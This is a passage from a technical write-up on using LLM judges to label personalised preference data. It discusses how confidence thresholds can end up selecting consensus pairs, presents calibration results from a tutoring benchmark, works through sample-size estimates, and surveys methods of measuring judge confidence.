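A judge may report high confidence because the profile makes this user's choice clear, or because nearly everyone would make the same choice. Both kinds of pair raise the accuracy of the kept labels, but only the first provides information about the individual.

Suppose that 95% of users would choose the same response on each of 30 pairs, and that users split evenly according to taste on another 70. A judge that cannot predict individual taste but can identify the 30 obvious pairs could be confident on exactly those. The tester would report 95% accuracy with 30% of labels kept, but a majority vote would score the same on those pairs. The filter would also remove every pair on which users split evenly, so a personalised model trained on the kept labels would learn the consensus. Dong and colleagues recommend prioritising high-confidence samples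 when comparing personalisation methods, but on pairs like these the method with the best generic answers would score highest.

The most direct evidence on what confident comparisons look like comes from a tutoring benchmark in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026). GPT-6 Luna read descriptions of invented students and chose between two tutors' answers. The researchers calculated its confidence from 16 sampled choices per comparison, covering both orders of the answers, and capped it at 0.9. Two of them then judged 204 of the comparisons from the same descriptions.

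| Judge's confidence | Comparisons | Average confidence | Authors chose the judge's favourite | Authors agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 38 | 59% | 61.8% | 55% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 78 | 80% | 66.0% | 63% |
| 0.9 (maximum) | 88 | 90% | 85.2% | 82% |

The judge was overconfident in the middle band, but its confidence was higher when the comparison was clearer to people. Keeping only the top band would therefore remove most of the cases on which two careful readers disagree. Those readers were judging for the same student, so this doesn't show that different students would agree on the remaining comparisons. No real student made any of the choices, and the descriptions contained many explicit wishes about teaching style, such as wanting a small worked example, which are far more relevant than PRISM's demographics.

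A stronger model can't settle a choice that the description leaves open. Puech and colleagues found no benefit from a larger judge, as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 agreed with the two authors about as often as GPT-6 Luna did.

### Measuring the gain among confident pairs

To find out whether confident labels contain information about the individual, a tester can measure how much the persona-conditioned judge improves on the unconditioned judge, using only the pairs where the persona-conditioned judge is confident.

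The published PRISM figures don't show how much the profile improves accuracy on the pairs where GPT-4 is confident. The overall gain of about 4.3 points amounts to some 43 net correct answers in 991 pairs. If all 43 were among GPT-4's 120 confident pairs, the judge without the profile would have been right on only 65 of those, and the gain there would be 36 points; if none were, it would be zero. GPT-4's 90% accuracy on the confident pairs is compatible with either. The religion run suggests a gain near the low end, because GPT-4 was right on 88% of its confident pairs with almost no profile, though those may have been different pairs.

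If the two judges differ on 12 of 120 confident pairs and the persona-conditioned judge is right on 9 of the 12, its accuracy is higher by (9 − 3)/120, or 5 points. But 120 pairs are too few to establish a gain of that size. If the judges differ on a tenth of pairs, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 2,000 confident pairs. If the judge is confident about an eighth of the data, the tester needs about 16,000 pairs in total, twice the number of conversations in PRISM.

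When several people have judged the same responses, as in Community Alignment, the tester can also compare how often they disagree on the kept pairs and on the dropped pairs. If they hardly ever disagree on the kept pairs, the threshold is mainly selecting pairs on which people agree. Reporting the share of labels kept for each user is also useful, because a filter may discard nearly all the labels from people with unusual tastes.

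### Better measures of confidence

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) compared several ways of asking ordinary LLM judges for their confidence and got the best results when it used a scale from 0 to 100 and invited them to express doubt while reasoning. In one of its prompts, the judge estimates how likely its answer is to be correct, which a tester can check directly against users' choices. Dong and colleagues' judge instead rates the evidence in the profile, so a rating of 30 does not mean a 30% chance of being right. It also gives its choice before any reasoning.

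An alternative is to sample the judge repeatedly, but the order of the responses has to change between samples. In the tutoring benchmark, four samples from one prompt were unanimous about three-quarters of the time. When Puech and colleagues also varied the order and labels of the responses, all four versions of the prompt favoured the same answer in only 54% to 55% of comparisons, so repeating a single prompt would have hidden much of the instability.

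The tester should apply a confidence threshold rather than ask the judge to abstain when unsure. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was often informative, but the models kept answering even when the penalty for errors made abstaining the better choice. Applying a threshold to their stated confidence afterwards would have avoided large losses.

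A cutoff that works for one judge may fail for another. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) tested stated confidence and other untrained measures, and none carried over reliably between datasets and judge models. A small estimator trained on some human labels for each judge and dataset did better. The profile itself may also shift the judge's stated confidence. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) told models to adopt different personalities while judging search results, and the personality changed how confident the models were when right and when wrong. Predicting someone else's choice is a different task, but if the effect carries over, a single cutoff would treat users differently based on how their profiles describe them.

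A judge can become less confident as it gets more information about the user. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026), two off-the-shelf models predicted which posts real users in Luxembourg would like. Longer histories made the predictions more accurate but the models less confident, so a fixed confidence threshold would have kept fewer labels as the labels became more accurate. Both models were overconfident, and both were less accurate than a simple statistical baseline. Fine-tuning on the task greatly reduced the overconfidence.

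Training also helps on PRISM. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* reports the average gap between a reward model's predicted probabilities and its accuracy. The gap was 8.4 points for a pooled model and 2.7 points for the paper's personalised model, which makes less extreme predictions when its evidence about a user is mixed.

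If a judge always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, there is no gap between its confidence and its accuracy, but its confidence can't separate good labels from bad ones. The Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, reflects both the gap and how well the probabilities separate good labels from bad. Always giving 50% scores 0.25, and always giving 60% with 60% accuracy scores 0.24. The pooled model, at 60.1% accuracy, also scored 0.24, while the personalised model scored 0.224. The personalised model's probabilities therefore separate easier pairs from harder ones, but only slightly.

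Even well-designed probabilities can't make up for an uninformative profile. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) gave fourteen recent models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and collected a probability for every possible answer to 68 survey questions. All fourteen predicted the employees' answers less accurately than the answer frequencies of 163 other respondents did, mainly because the models' average predictions were inaccurate. Correcting those averages would help, but a regression fitted to the same profile fields beat the frequencies by only 1.0%.
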